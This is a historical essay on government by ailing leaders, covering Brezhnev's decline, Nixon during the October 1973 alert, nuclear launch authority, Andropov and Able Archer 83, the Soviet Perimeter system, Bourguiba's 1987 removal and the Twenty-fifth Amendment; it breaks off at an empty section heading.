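Salter's *The Politburo and Soviet Decision-Making*, a CIA study from the early 1970s, describes a weekly routine before the decline in which Brezhnev decided what the Politburo would discuss, summed up the debate and ruled on disputes. He was not a dictator and could not override a majority on an important matter, but his signature made decisions valid between meetings. Even secondary questions tended to go to the top. The system therefore depended heavily on his attention.

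| Task | Before the decline | After 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and agenda | Brezhnev reviews proposals at the start of the week. | Chernenko prepares the papers and puts them in front of him to sign. |
| Politburo meetings | They last several hours, and Brezhnev announces the consensus. | They shrink to as little as 45 minutes. |
| Detailed policy | Party secretaries settle differences with the members responsible. | A growing number of Politburo commissions draft decisions in advance. |
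| Foreign policy | Brezhnev negotiates in person. | Andropov, the foreign minister Andrei Gromyko and the defence minister decide, and Brezhnev approves. |
| Speeches | Aides write them. Brezhnev has them read aloud and weighs each word. | Aides write them. Brezhnev reads them out from enlarged type. |

Chernenko ran the General Department, which circulated the Politburo's papers, so he was ideally placed to control access to Brezhnev. By November 1975 Brezhnev's own assistants could not reach him even by telephone, and Politburo members had to go through Chernenko, who had orders not to disturb Brezhnev. Brezhnev kept personal control only over appointments, which meant he could still end the career of anyone who governed in his place.

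Andrei Grechko was defence minister until he died in April 1976, and Dmitri Ustinov succeeded him. Zubok describes Ustinov, Gromyko and Andropov as an uneasy alliance of ageing officials. They avoided meeting privately in case Brezhnev suspected a plot, and each was reluctant to question the others in their own field. The three could do Brezhnev's work between them, but nobody else could tell the defence minister that he was wrong.

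The war in Angola exposed this gap early. By one account, the three first advised sending only non-military aid to the MPLA, a left-wing movement, then reversed themselves within days when a request for weapons arrived. In August 1975 Brezhnev refused to transport Cuban troops to Angola, but by November Cubans were fighting there. Gromyko's deputy later said that the Cubans had led Soviet officers in Cuba to believe Moscow had agreed. Meanwhile, Brezhnev had listened to two advisers argue over whether Angola would damage relations with Washington, and had avoided taking sides.

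### What people saw at the time

Anatoly Chernyaev, an official in the party's International Department, kept a private diary throughout these years. In February 1975 he recorded that foreign radio stations and ordinary people were already passing on rumours that Brezhnev's illness was irreversible and that successors were in view (*Советская политика 1972-1991 гг*). By September he wrote that business had stopped because everything important depended on Brezhnev. On 14 January 1978 he called Brezhnev "completely senile" and thought it shameful that Soviet people were in the same position as the Chinese in the year before Mao's death (*The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1978*).

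Chernyaev's dated diary entries are better evidence than most memoirs, but he was a frustrated reformer, and in January 1978 he was judging a man who had appeared in public once in over a month. He also recorded good days, such as 24 May 1977, when he found Brezhnev alert and his report on the new constitution clear and businesslike. Eight days later he wrote that Brezhnev could only read out what others had written for him in large letters.

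The public saw much of Brezhnev's decline too. In early 1977 Chernyaev wrote in *The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1977* that he doubted anyone could watch the month of televised awards for Brezhnev's 70th birthday without indignation or laughter. A year later viewers heard Brezhnev stammer through speech after speech, including one that Chernyaev had written and Brezhnev delivered word for word. Viewers pitied and mocked him, and some were furious with his inner circle for not stopping him.

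Foreign governments had only fragmentary information about Brezhnev's health. The CIA's *Brezhnev's Position* (1975) reviewed his standing after he went into hospital and cancelled a visit to Cairo. In April 1978, three months after Chernyaev's verdict, American intelligence sources told the press that Brezhnev was coping reasonably well and seemed fit enough to travel to a summit, according to *U.S. has list of Brezhnev ills*. When he addressed a party congress in Prague at 74, Time's *Ailing but determined* reported that an ambulance followed his limousine.

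### The arms talks, from Vladivostok to Vienna

Brezhnev did his hardest negotiating on the trip during which he collapsed. The two sides could agree on equal limits for long-range nuclear weapons only if the Soviet Union stopped counting the American forces based around its borders. In return, the Americans would drop their demand for limits on the largest Soviet missiles. The Politburo had not authorised this. Brezhnev telephoned Moscow and won over Andropov, Ustinov and Kosygin. Grechko gave way only after Brezhnev shouted at him loudly enough for aides to hear through the walls and threatened to break off the talks and fly home for an emergency meeting. Within two days, Brezhnev had weighed a new offer, changed his position and forced the change through, which shows that his executive function was still working during the talks, whatever the state of his arteries.

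The treaty still took another four and a half years. Much of the delay came from Washington. Congress turned against détente, the policy of easing tension between the superpowers, and Ford lost the 1976 election. His successor, Jimmy Carter, set aside the Vladivostok terms and proposed deep cuts, including half of the Soviet Union's largest missiles. Zubok writes that Brezhnev was enraged because he felt he had sacrificed his health for the Vladivostok agreement, and another round of bargaining was more than he could manage.

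Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, brought the proposals to Moscow on 28 March 1977. Brezhnev was irritable, and he and Gromyko interrupted Vance so often that he never read out his second, more flexible offer. Brezhnev's diary entry for that day says he worked on coded cables with an assistant but left before finishing to watch television. A healthy Brezhnev would also have rejected the deep cuts, since his military would not accept them, and Zubok considers the gap between the two governments more important than Brezhnev's health. In better health, though, he might have let Vance finish presenting the fallback offer. The generals disliked that offer too, because it left out limits on some bombers and cruise missiles, but it could have opened the way to a compromise.

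Brezhnev, on Gromyko's advice, had also told Carter he would meet him only when a treaty was ready to sign, so the two did not meet until June 1979, in Vienna. By then Brezhnev was, in Zubok's words, "on the verge of physical and mental disintegration". He signed the treaty that others had negotiated, and afterwards told his colleagues that Carter was "quite a nice guy, after all". Carter had discreetly handed him ideas for deeper reductions, but nothing came of them.

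Zubok concludes that détente would have continued if Brezhnev had still been willing to make a determined effort to work with the American president. This gives too little weight to American politics. A vigorous Brezhnev could not have made Congress friendlier to Ford, and the Soviet intervention in Angola hurt relations regardless of his health. There is a convincing case for the more limited claim that after 1975 nobody in Moscow had both the authority and the energy to repeat what Brezhnev had done by telephone from Vladivostok.

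### The decision not to invade Poland

Strikes in the summer of 1980 led to Solidarity, an independent Polish trade union that became a mass movement against communist rule. It threatened Soviet control of central Europe more seriously than the Czechoslovak reforms had in 1968, when a far healthier Brezhnev sent in the army. In 1980 and 1981 the Soviet leaders held military manoeuvres and pressed Poland's government to crush the movement, but they did not invade. On 10 December 1981 Andropov told the Politburo that the Soviet Union should not send in troops even if Solidarity took control of Poland. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the Polish leader, declared martial law three days later.

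Puchenkov (2023), in *Штрихи к портрету Брежнева*, says Brezhnev firmly opposed an invasion and cites this as proof that he could still make sound decisions. Men who had worked closely with Brezhnev told Puchenkov that the leader's mind and instinct for power functioned to the last day. They were loyal to him and spoke nearly forty years later, so their opinion of his mind is weak evidence. His opposition to an invasion is easier to believe because his colleagues also opposed one, but for the same reason it isn't evidence that he decided the matter.

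The circumstances also favoured caution. The Soviet army was already at war in Afghanistan, and Poland had more than twice as many people as Czechoslovakia. Zubok gives fear of the American reaction only a marginal role. Martial law was a bad outcome for Poles, and it cost Moscow support abroad even without an invasion. Chernyaev (2022) recorded in *The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1982* that the Italian Communist Party broke with the Soviet model within weeks.

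In December 1979, Andropov and Ustinov persuaded Brezhnev to approve an invasion of Afghanistan, which he had opposed in March. They and Gromyko hid the preparations from the rest of the Politburo. When the chief of the General Staff warned against the plan, Andropov told him to leave policy to the party. Brezhnev later complained to Andropov and Ustinov that they had got him "into this mess."

Brezhnev was no healthier in 1981 than in 1979, so his condition alone can't explain why the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan but not Poland. The way his colleagues reached the two decisions may explain it better. They argued over Poland for more than a year in front of the whole Politburo, which gave them many chances to consider the consequences of invading. Because Brezhnev was failing, the quality of a decision depended unusually heavily on how widely the people around him discussed it.

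### Why his colleagues kept him in office

According to Puchenkov, Brezhnev asked to retire several times in his last years, and the Politburo refused. The evidence is interviews with Brezhnev's photographer, his bodyguard and the commandant of his country house, who also said Brezhnev's wife wanted him to retire. These men had no obvious reason to invent the story, but it flatters Brezhnev and blames his colleagues for keeping him in office. Yet in 1978, already very ill, he told the world chess champion Anatoly Karpov, half joking, that a man who has taken the crown should hold on to it and give it to nobody. A year earlier he had pensioned off the head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, and taken the title himself.

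Puchenkov suggests that Brezhnev's offers to resign were insincere at first and became sincere later. Brezhnev's colleagues could not know when that changed, and feared that an offer might be a trap to find out who wanted him gone. Anyone who agreed too quickly could lose his job, so begging Brezhnev to stay was the safe choice.

Brezhnev's colleagues also benefited from keeping him in office. Andropov, Gromyko and the defence minister dominated foreign policy only because they acted in his name, and a new leader might have brought in his own people. When Gorbachev came to work in Moscow, Andropov told him, "The main thing for us is Leonid Ilyich and his support." In Roy Medvedev's harsher account, corrupt officials led Brezhnev by the hand because they were safe as long as he ruled. Both accounts make Brezhnev a good example of Post and Robins's "captive king", and leaders' supporters in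 other countries have much the same incentives.

The party had no regular way to replace its leader and no procedure to make retirement safe. The only leader since Stalin to leave office alive was Nikita Khrushchev, whom Brezhnev and others had forced out in 1964. Official histories then stopped mentioning him for about twenty years.

In February 1975, within three months of the Vladivostok summit, the Politburo held an emergency session on Brezhnev's health. Its members formally acknowledged the problem and chose to manage it, resolving unanimously that he should work less "in the interests of the party and the country". Chazov and his staff helped to conceal his decline. *Before Putin, a String of Unhealthy Russian Leaders*, in The Moscow Times, quotes Chazov's admission that it became harder and harder "to maintain even the appearance of Brezhnev as an active and intelligent leader".

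### Bad decisions and missing decisions

Failures to decide probably did more of the damage that Brezhnev's illness can explain than bad decisions did. They are harder to trace than a bad decision such as sending troops into Afghanistan, for which the record has a date, a signature and a list of people who argued for it. They are also easy to confuse with deliberate restraint. Letting Kosygin wait three days for a telephone call was neglect, whereas keeping troops out of Poland was a choice that the leadership defended for more than a year.

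A healthy Brezhnev with the same beliefs would probably have left the planned economy much as it was, so the economy is a weaker example of harm through inaction than its popularity suggests. He had disliked risky reform when he was well, and the general and historian Dmitri Volkogonov described him as wanting to achieve everything without changing anything. Rising oil prices during the 1970s also lifted the country's yearly earnings from oil and gas exports to about $20 billion, which made change look less urgent. Some harm might still have been avoided. Chernyaev wrote in January 1978 of contracts with Western companies to build factories that the country badly needed. Soviet planners then found that they had no labour or materials for them, and the penalties for delay would exceed the cost of starting construction. An attentive leader might have rescued some of these projects.

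Military spending is a better example, though not a perfect one. In December 1975 Brezhnev complained to his speechwriters that whenever the Americans announced an increase, his Ministry of Defence told him it could no longer guarantee the country's security. "And I do give them money, again and again," he said. He understood the problem, but even at his healthiest he had rarely challenged the generals on missiles, and in 1973 he had refused to discuss a new medium-range type with the West Germans. He had, however, overruled his defence minister at Vladivostok, and in October 1973, when American forces went on nuclear alert during a war in the Middle East, he had rejected several colleagues' proposals to mobilise. After 1975, when the ministry brought him its requests, he wanted the meeting to end so that he could go hunting.

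## Nixon in 1973–74 and Andropov in 1983: nuclear command under a failing leader

Brezhnev's colleagues had more than a year to decide about Poland, but a nuclear attack would leave a leader almost no time. In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he may have less than ten minutes to decide after a warning of incoming missiles. During the Middle East war of October 1973, officials put American forces on worldwide alert while President Richard Nixon slept. Ten years later Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, led the Soviet Union from a hospital during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

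### How an American launch order works

The president's exclusive power to order a nuclear strike is called sole authority. Americans adopted it partly to keep the decision away from generals. At a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017), the first on the subject in either house's foreign affairs committee since 1976, the opening statement explained that an elected leader had to control such weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, sets out the procedure, partly from interviews with Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces:

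1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once. If officers find the threat credible, they bring the president into an emergency conference. Radar can confirm the missiles' track about ten minutes after launch.
2. The president considers his options. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with a short menu of prepared strikes. The president may consult advisers or ignore them, and he may choose to wait.
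3. He proves his identity with a code printed on a card and gives his order to a command centre, usually the one in the Pentagon.
4. The command centre turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute.
5. Launch crews check the message against codes from a locked safe. Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can call them back.

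The president's launch code confirms his identity, but not whether he is sober or understands what he has heard. The defence secretary does not have to approve the order, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) notes that the president's military advisers must transmit and carry out his decision.

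Military law also obliges officers to refuse an illegal order. In practice, only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to do so. Missile crews underground would not know why the order had come. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five two-person crews, and two crews are enough to launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse without preventing a launch. In late 1973 Harold Hering, a major training for missile crew duty, asked his instructors how he could know that an order came from a sane president, as Literary Hub's *How We Learned to Start Fearing the Bomb, Again* recounts. The Air Force later discharged him.

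If a president ordered a strike when there was no crisis, officers would have time to ask why. Kehler thinks they would ask, and that a launch on a whim is extremely unlikely. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that he worries more about a president who becomes erratic during a war, when a strike is easier to justify legally. A missile warning would be more dangerous still, because land-based missiles may be lost if they stay in their silos. Brezhnev's staff could often wait until he was more alert, but a president who was sedated or confused then would not have that time. Failing to decide would probably be less dangerous than acting rashly, since submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

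In 2026 the US president still has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a programme to replace the command network, which supports that authority and by some estimates has 250 separate systems. One bill introduced in 2025 would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike, and another would require the defence secretary to certify that the order was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle objects that officials might argue over what counts as a first strike, and that certification would give an unelected official a veto. Neither bill would give a president more time after a missile warning.

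According to Wellerstein (2020), authority to use nuclear weapons appears to rest with a single head of state in practically every nuclear-armed state. Russia's published doctrine gives the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have nuclear briefcases, and outside experts disagree about whether either must confirm his order. In China, authority probably lies with the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, but outsiders don't know whether he could act without his colleagues. China long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have slowed any launch, but it now keeps more of them ready. In 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear whether either country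 had acted on this.

### The night of 24–25 October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, while Nixon was fighting to survive the Watergate scandal. On the first day of the war Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, urged the White House chief of staff, Alexander Haig, to keep Nixon in Florida to avoid "any hysterical moves", according to the National Security Archive. On 11 October Kissinger told an aide that Nixon could not take a call from the British prime minister because the president had been "loaded" when Kissinger last spoke to him.

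Yet Nixon made one of the war's better decisions three days later. Kissinger wanted to limit the American airlift of weapons to Israel, but Nixon insisted on a full one, arguing that the Arab states would blame Washington as much for three planes as for 300. *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, part of the Pentagon's official history by the OSD Historical Office, says Nixon understood the problem far better than Kissinger did.

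Nixon's position collapsed on 20 October, when he had the Watergate prosecutor dismissed and the attorney general resigned in protest. According to the official history, he was reportedly drinking heavily in the following days. The University of Otago's description of the study of 51 leaders counts his drinking as impairment during the crisis, but the evidence from the night of the alert mainly shows that he was distraught and then asleep.

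That evening, 24 October, Nixon telephoned Kissinger, who had never heard him so agitated. Nixon said his enemies wanted to kill him and that he might "physically die". Kissinger did not tell him that Moscow had just backed a proposal to send Soviet and American troops to enforce a ceasefire. At 9.35 p.m. the Soviet ambassador read Kissinger a letter in which Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might act alone if the Americans would not join such a force.

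Kissinger asked Haig whether to wake the president, and Haig said no. When Kissinger asked again at 10.20, Haig ignored the question, although he had just said that Nixon must be part of everything they did. Haig wanted the meeting held at the White House, where Kissinger could more plausibly claim to be acting for the president. The vice presidency was vacant because Spiro Agnew had resigned on 10 October and the Senate had not yet confirmed Gerald Ford. Without a vice president, nobody could have used Section 4, the constitutional procedure for declaring a president unable to serve.

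Seven unelected officials began meeting at about 10.40 p.m. At 11.41 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Thomas Moorer, ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness for war and the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. Strategic Air Command prepared more than a thousand aircraft. After midnight the group moved aircraft carriers, recalled 75 bombers from Guam and alerted an airborne division. It also agreed on a stern reply to Brezhnev in Nixon's name. Nixon heard about the decisions in the morning and approved them.

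Two days later Nixon told reporters that he had ordered the alert himself, shortly after midnight, but Moorer's order had gone out before then. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, remembered Haig going in and out of the meeting to report what the president had agreed to. The official history suggests that either Haig was pretending to consult Nixon or Schlesinger was protecting the fiction that the president was in charge. Kissinger had reasons to present himself as in command, but the records of his calls with Haig support his version.

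The officials had some grounds for alarm. Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and Moscow had stopped its own airlift to the Arab states, perhaps to free the planes for troops. JTA reports that, according to declassified CIA briefings, American intelligence also suspected a Soviet ship of carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. But Brezhnev had added the threat himself as a bluff, and his government had no serious plan to intervene.

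The group misjudged Brezhnev's motives. He was angry because he suspected, correctly, that Kissinger had encouraged Israel to keep fighting after the ceasefire. Kissinger had told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Washington would not protest violently if something happened overnight while he was flying home. Schlesinger did not know about this assurance, so he could not point out that restraining Israel might answer Brezhnev's complaint. He and Kissinger thought the Soviets were exploiting Watergate, which the Kremlin barely understood. Brezhnev simply waited for Nixon to calm down.

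A healthy Nixon would probably have agreed to an alert. He approved this one within hours, and in October 1969 he had ordered a secret nuclear alert to frighten Moscow over Vietnam. A healthy Nixon might also have asked Kissinger what he had told the Israelis.

### Schlesinger's instruction of August 1974

In the summer of 1974, with impeachment approaching, Nixon told members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and "in 25 minutes, millions of people will be dead". Nichols writes in *The President's Weapon* that Nixon was probably describing the burden of the office, not making a threat.

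Nixon resigned on 9 August. Two weeks later, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had told the Joint Chiefs to inform him at once of any White House orders and not to act on them without his approval. Ford, now president, was stunned to learn that Schlesinger was the source of the reports. The OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense* quotes Schlesinger's later explanation that any order reaching the military "other than through me" was to come to him first. His explanation covered all orders, including those for troop movements. In Knight-Boyle's version, Schlesinger told officers to seek approval from him or Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch.

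Accounts differ on whether Schlesinger gave the instruction. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the story rests on his word alone. The Pentagon's messages to commanders on 8 and 9 August called for vigilance and loyalty to the new president, but did not tell anyone to hold back orders. Several senior officers later called Schlesinger's message ridiculous or insulting. But according to Axios' *First look* (2022), the writer Garrett Graff found a soldier from a nuclear-armed unit who remembered the order. The Pentagon's official history also accepts Schlesinger's account.

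A spoken instruction to a few generals might not have left a document, so the lack of one is weak evidence against Schlesinger's account. One soldier's memory, reported almost fifty years later, is not much stronger evidence for it. Schlesinger probably did say something like this to the Joint Chiefs, but there is little evidence that it would have stopped a launch crew.

Schlesinger's legal authority depended on the kind of order. *Clarifying the Issue of Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (Trachtenberg, 2021) quotes the former Pentagon official Douglas Feith, who describes a chain of command running from the president and the defence secretary to the senior commanders. On that view, Schlesinger could reasonably insist that orders to move troops pass through him. But according to Literary Hub, neither the defence secretary nor the Joint Chiefs are in the chain for nuclear orders. Schlesinger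 could ask officers to telephone him, but he had no recognised right to forbid them to carry out a lawful launch order. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had no such right either when he told officers in January 2021 to involve him if President Trump gave a nuclear order.

Schlesinger's instruction might have helped if Nixon had drunkenly ordered a strike in peacetime and the officers had obeyed Schlesinger instead. During a real attack, the extra telephone call could have used up much of the time available to respond. No evidence has emerged that Nixon planned to use force to stay in office, so the arrangement went untested. The 1973 meeting is a better test of working around the president. It kept a distraught Nixon out of a dangerous decision, but it handed control to an official who had helped to cause the crisis and had not told his colleagues about his role.

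A president can also lawfully prepare for his own absence. On the day Nixon left office, Ford put into effect standing instructions, dating back to Eisenhower, for using nuclear weapons in an emergency, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Such instructions could let commanders use the weapons if they could not reach the president, but they were also dangerous because they increased the number of people who could order a nuclear strike. Knight-Boyle dates the last formal delegation of this kind to 1992.

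### Andropov in hospital

Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982, aged 68. His kidneys failed in February 1983, and he depended on dialysis from then on. Kidney failure can cause confusion, which dialysis usually relieves, though it often leaves patients exhausted. Visitors to his bedside mostly remembered him as physically wasted but mentally clear. They were his protégés, but nobody has contradicted them with testimony of mental decline like that about Brezhnev.

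On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Air defence commanders in the Far East decided to shoot, and a healthy leader in Moscow would probably not have known in time to stop them. Andropov's health matters more to how the government responded. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador who had read Brezhnev's letter to Kissinger, wrote in his memoir *In Confidence* (1995) that Andropov privately called the shooting a gross blunder. But the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, persuaded him not to admit it. Andropov left for a holiday in Crimea on the day of the shooting, and Konstantin Chernenko chaired the next day's Politburo meeting. The government did not admit the shooting until 6 September. A stronger Andropov might have stayed and overruled Ustinov, though Soviet leaders in good health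 had also lied about such incidents.

Andropov was still in Crimea on the night of 25–26 September, when a Soviet satellite system signalled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the signal as a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Days later Andropov developed an infection and went into a Moscow hospital. When he missed the Red Square parade on 7 November, officials said he had a cold. He remained in hospital until he died on 9 February 1984.

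NATO's exercise Able Archer 83 began at about the same time and ended on 11 November. Headquarters staff practised the steps from conventional war to nuclear strikes, using new message procedures. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, and some of their aircraft may have carried nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level.

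American reviews disagreed about the danger. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, criticised that estimate as overconfident. Its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"*, declassified in 2015, said the United States might unintentionally have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

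The historian Simon Miles rejects this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using archives from the former Soviet bloc, he found that its military and intelligence services followed the exercise without expecting an attack. The historian Mark Kramer has pointed out that the known Politburo records contain no discussion of the exercise. The board had better access to secret American intelligence, but part of its case relied on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain. He knew what Moscow had told its agents to look for but much less about what its leaders believed. There is good evidence for a regional alert, but poor evidence that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering a strike.

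Andropov already feared a surprise attack in 1981, when, as head of the KGB, he helped launch a worldwide search for signs of one. His illness did not create that fear, but it made him harder to reach and left Ustinov and the generals with more influence. If the September alarm had come in November, with no Petrov to question it, officers would have had only minutes to put the decision to Andropov, who was on dialysis.

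### Perimeter

Soviet engineers had been working since 1974 on a system called Perimeter, which was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. The main accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who worked on it, and from David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on him and other insiders. They describe these steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff activates the system, which is normally dormant.
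2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as tremors, flashes and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, a small crew of officers in a deep bunker gains the authority to launch.
5. The crew fires command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders by radio.
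6. Surviving nuclear missiles receive the orders and launch without further action by their own crews.

The sensing and the final launches were automatic, but people had to activate the system and fire the command rockets. Hoffman reports that the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In a 1992 interview, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former general in the missile forces, described a more automatic system, in which the sensors themselves could trigger the command rockets. It is also unclear how much freedom the bunker crew had to refuse.

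Yarynich told Wired magazine in 2009 that Perimeter was partly a safeguard against haste. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. Hoffman connects this with the frailty of the Soviet leaders of the time. Brezhnev was afraid of such decisions even before his worst years. General Andrian Danilevich recalled that when Brezhnev had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads in a 1972 exercise, his hand trembled and he repeatedly asked whether it was safe.

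Insider accounts therefore give good support to the claim that Perimeter's designers wanted to spare a leader from deciding in minutes, but it is mostly an inference that they did so because their leaders were ill. The project began in 1974, when Brezhnev still worked twelve-hour days, and its main purpose was to survive an attack on Moscow. It also came too late for Andropov, who died nine months before it passed its main test in November 1984. It went on duty in January 1985 under Chernenko, who was dying of lung and heart disease.

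## Removing an incapacitated leader: Tunisia in 1987 and the Twenty-fifth Amendment

Three Soviet leaders died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, partly because their party had no regular way to retire them. Tunisia's constitution provided for replacing a president who could no longer serve, but it had no rules for deciding when a president had reached that point. On 7 November 1987 the prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, used this omission to depose Habib Bourguiba, who had led the country since independence in 1956. The United States has a far more detailed procedure in Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which has never been used.

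### The doctors' certificate

Bourguiba was officially 84 and had been president for life since the mid-1970s when Ben Ali replaced him in 1987. He had made Ben Ali, an army general, prime minister only five weeks earlier, and Ben Ali had stayed on as interior minister. In *Tunisia Calm as Bourguiba Is Replaced*, Meisler (1987) reported from Tunis that troops surrounded the presidential palace after midnight. Seven doctors issued a report on Bourguiba's health at 6 a.m., and half an hour later Ben Ali announced that he had taken over.

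Ben Ali claimed that the doctors had examined Bourguiba, according to Time's *Defeat of the Supreme Combatant*, but they probably had not done so that night. They seem to have delivered their report at the interior ministry while the president was apparently still at the palace. Their statement referred to "consultation, discussion and evaluation" but gave no diagnosis or findings. In a French account quoted by Military Wiki, one of them protested that he had not seen Bourguiba for two years. The CIA's *Tunisia* (1987) counts six doctors and describes some as his personal physicians, so they may have known his condition from earlier visits. But Ben Ali had sent in the troops before he had the certificate, so he can't have based his decision on the doctors' opinion.

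The legal basis for the removal was Article 57 of the constitution, which made the prime minister president if the president died, resigned or became incapable. Ben Ali told the country that it covered "incapacity for medical reasons" (Los Angeles Times, 1987). The article did not specify who had to establish the incapacity, so Ben Ali, who as prime minister stood to gain the presidency, could choose the doctors, the place and the time.

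Bourguiba was very likely unfit to govern. He had recently appointed an ambassador to the United Nations and soon afterwards appointed someone else. A Western resident of Tunis told Meisler that Bourguiba had been in "a state of almost idiocy" on his last television appearance, and CIA analysts also thought him increasingly feeble and erratic. Förstl suspects Alzheimer's disease, with the first symptoms in 1980. However, Bourguiba lived until 2000, and few people survive for 20 years with Alzheimer's that begins in their late seventies, so the date or the diagnosis may be wrong.

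In September a court had sentenced the leader of Tunisia's main Islamist movement and others to long prison terms, but Bourguiba was insisting on new trials and death sentences. The CIA thought this demand probably determined when Ben Ali acted, because executions would have provoked violence and damaged Tunisia's reputation abroad. A healthy autocrat might have made the same demand, so Bourguiba's incapacity doesn't explain why Ben Ali acted that week.

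Hardly anyone objected to the takeover, and even the Islamists approved. Ben Ali promised more freedom for parties and newspapers and an end to presidencies for life. Ten years later, MERIP's *Authoritarianism and Civil Society in Tunisia* (1997) described a widely believed rumour that the government planned to strip some opponents of their citizenship. Amnesty International reported that the authorities had arrested thousands of real or suspected opponents since late 1990, convicted most of them in unfair trials and failed to investigate complaints of torture properly. Ben Ali ruled for 23 years, until an uprising drove him out in January 2011.

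A proper examination would probably not have changed the outcome, because it would have found Bourguiba unfit and the same article would then have made Ben Ali president without an election. The constitution needed better ways both to establish incapacity and to choose a successor.

### Handing over power voluntarily

The Twenty-fifth Amendment has separate procedures for presidents who agree that they are unable to serve and for those who don't or can't agree. Under Section 3, a president tells the leaders of both houses of Congress in writing that he is unable to carry out his duties. The vice president becomes acting president until the president sends a second letter taking his powers back.

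Before a colon operation in July 1985, Ronald Reagan handed power to Vice President George H. W. Bush for about eight hours, although he wrote that he doubted the amendment was meant for such short absences. George W. Bush handed over power for two colonoscopies, in 2002 and 2007, and Joe Biden for one in 2021. None of these three transfers lasted much more than two hours.

Each time a president has used Section 3, he was about to have an anaesthetic or sedation on a known date and expected to be back at work soon. No president has used it for depression, heavy medication or failing memory. It doesn't help when a president has anosognosia, because he doesn't recognise that he is ill and so sees no reason to hand over power. It might have suited Woodrow Wilson in April 1920, when he talked of making way for the vice president, because it would have let him step aside without resigning.

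### Section 4, step by step

If the president can't or won't hand over power, the procedure has up to five steps:

1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments declare in writing that the president is unable to carry out his duties. With 15 departments, that takes eight department heads. The vice president becomes acting president at once.
2. The president may reply in writing that no inability exists.
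3. The vice president and a majority of the department heads then have four days to repeat their declaration. If they don't, the president takes back his powers. On the usual reading, the vice president stays in charge during those four days.
4. If they do repeat it, Congress has to decide. It must meet within 48 hours if it is not in session, and it normally has 21 days from the second declaration to vote.
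5. If two-thirds of each house find the president unable to serve, the vice president continues as acting president. If either house falls short, or the 21 days run out, the president returns to power.

The Twenty-fifth Amendment does not define inability or require anyone to consult a doctor. If the president is in a coma and can't reply, the procedure ends after the first step, a single letter declaring the president unable to serve.

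Section 4 is harder to carry through than impeachment if the president objects. The House can impeach by a simple majority, 218 votes if all 435 members take part, and the Senate can then remove the president with 67 of its 100 votes. Section 4 also requires 67 senators, plus 290 House members and the prior agreement of the vice president and a majority of the cabinet. A president can therefore defeat it with the support of 146 House members, 34 senators, or the vice president alone.

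Section 4 also achieves less than impeachment. A president who loses the final vote keeps his title and can later declare himself fit again, which restarts the process, although Axios' *Dems file long-shot 25th Amendment bill targeting Trump* (2026) describes that vote as one on permanent removal. But Section 4 is much faster, since it transfers power on the first day, whereas an impeached president keeps his powers throughout the trial.

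The vice president gains power from a finding of inability, as Ben Ali did, so the drafters deliberately set these thresholds to keep a vice president from holding power for long without broad support. But the vice president and cabinet, who must act first, are the people least likely to do so. The president chose them, and until they send the declaration he can dismiss any department head he suspects. They also risk looking like usurpers, as Vice President Thomas Marshall feared he would in 1919.

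In March 1981, after a gunman shot Reagan, White House lawyers prepared the papers to transfer his powers, but nobody signed them. In January 2021, after Donald Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, the House voted 223 to 205 to urge Vice President Mike Pence to use Section 4. He refused, writing that the amendment was not a means of "punishment or usurpation". No vice president has yet faced a president so obviously incapacitated that refusing to act would have been harder to defend than acting.

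### A commission in place of the cabinet

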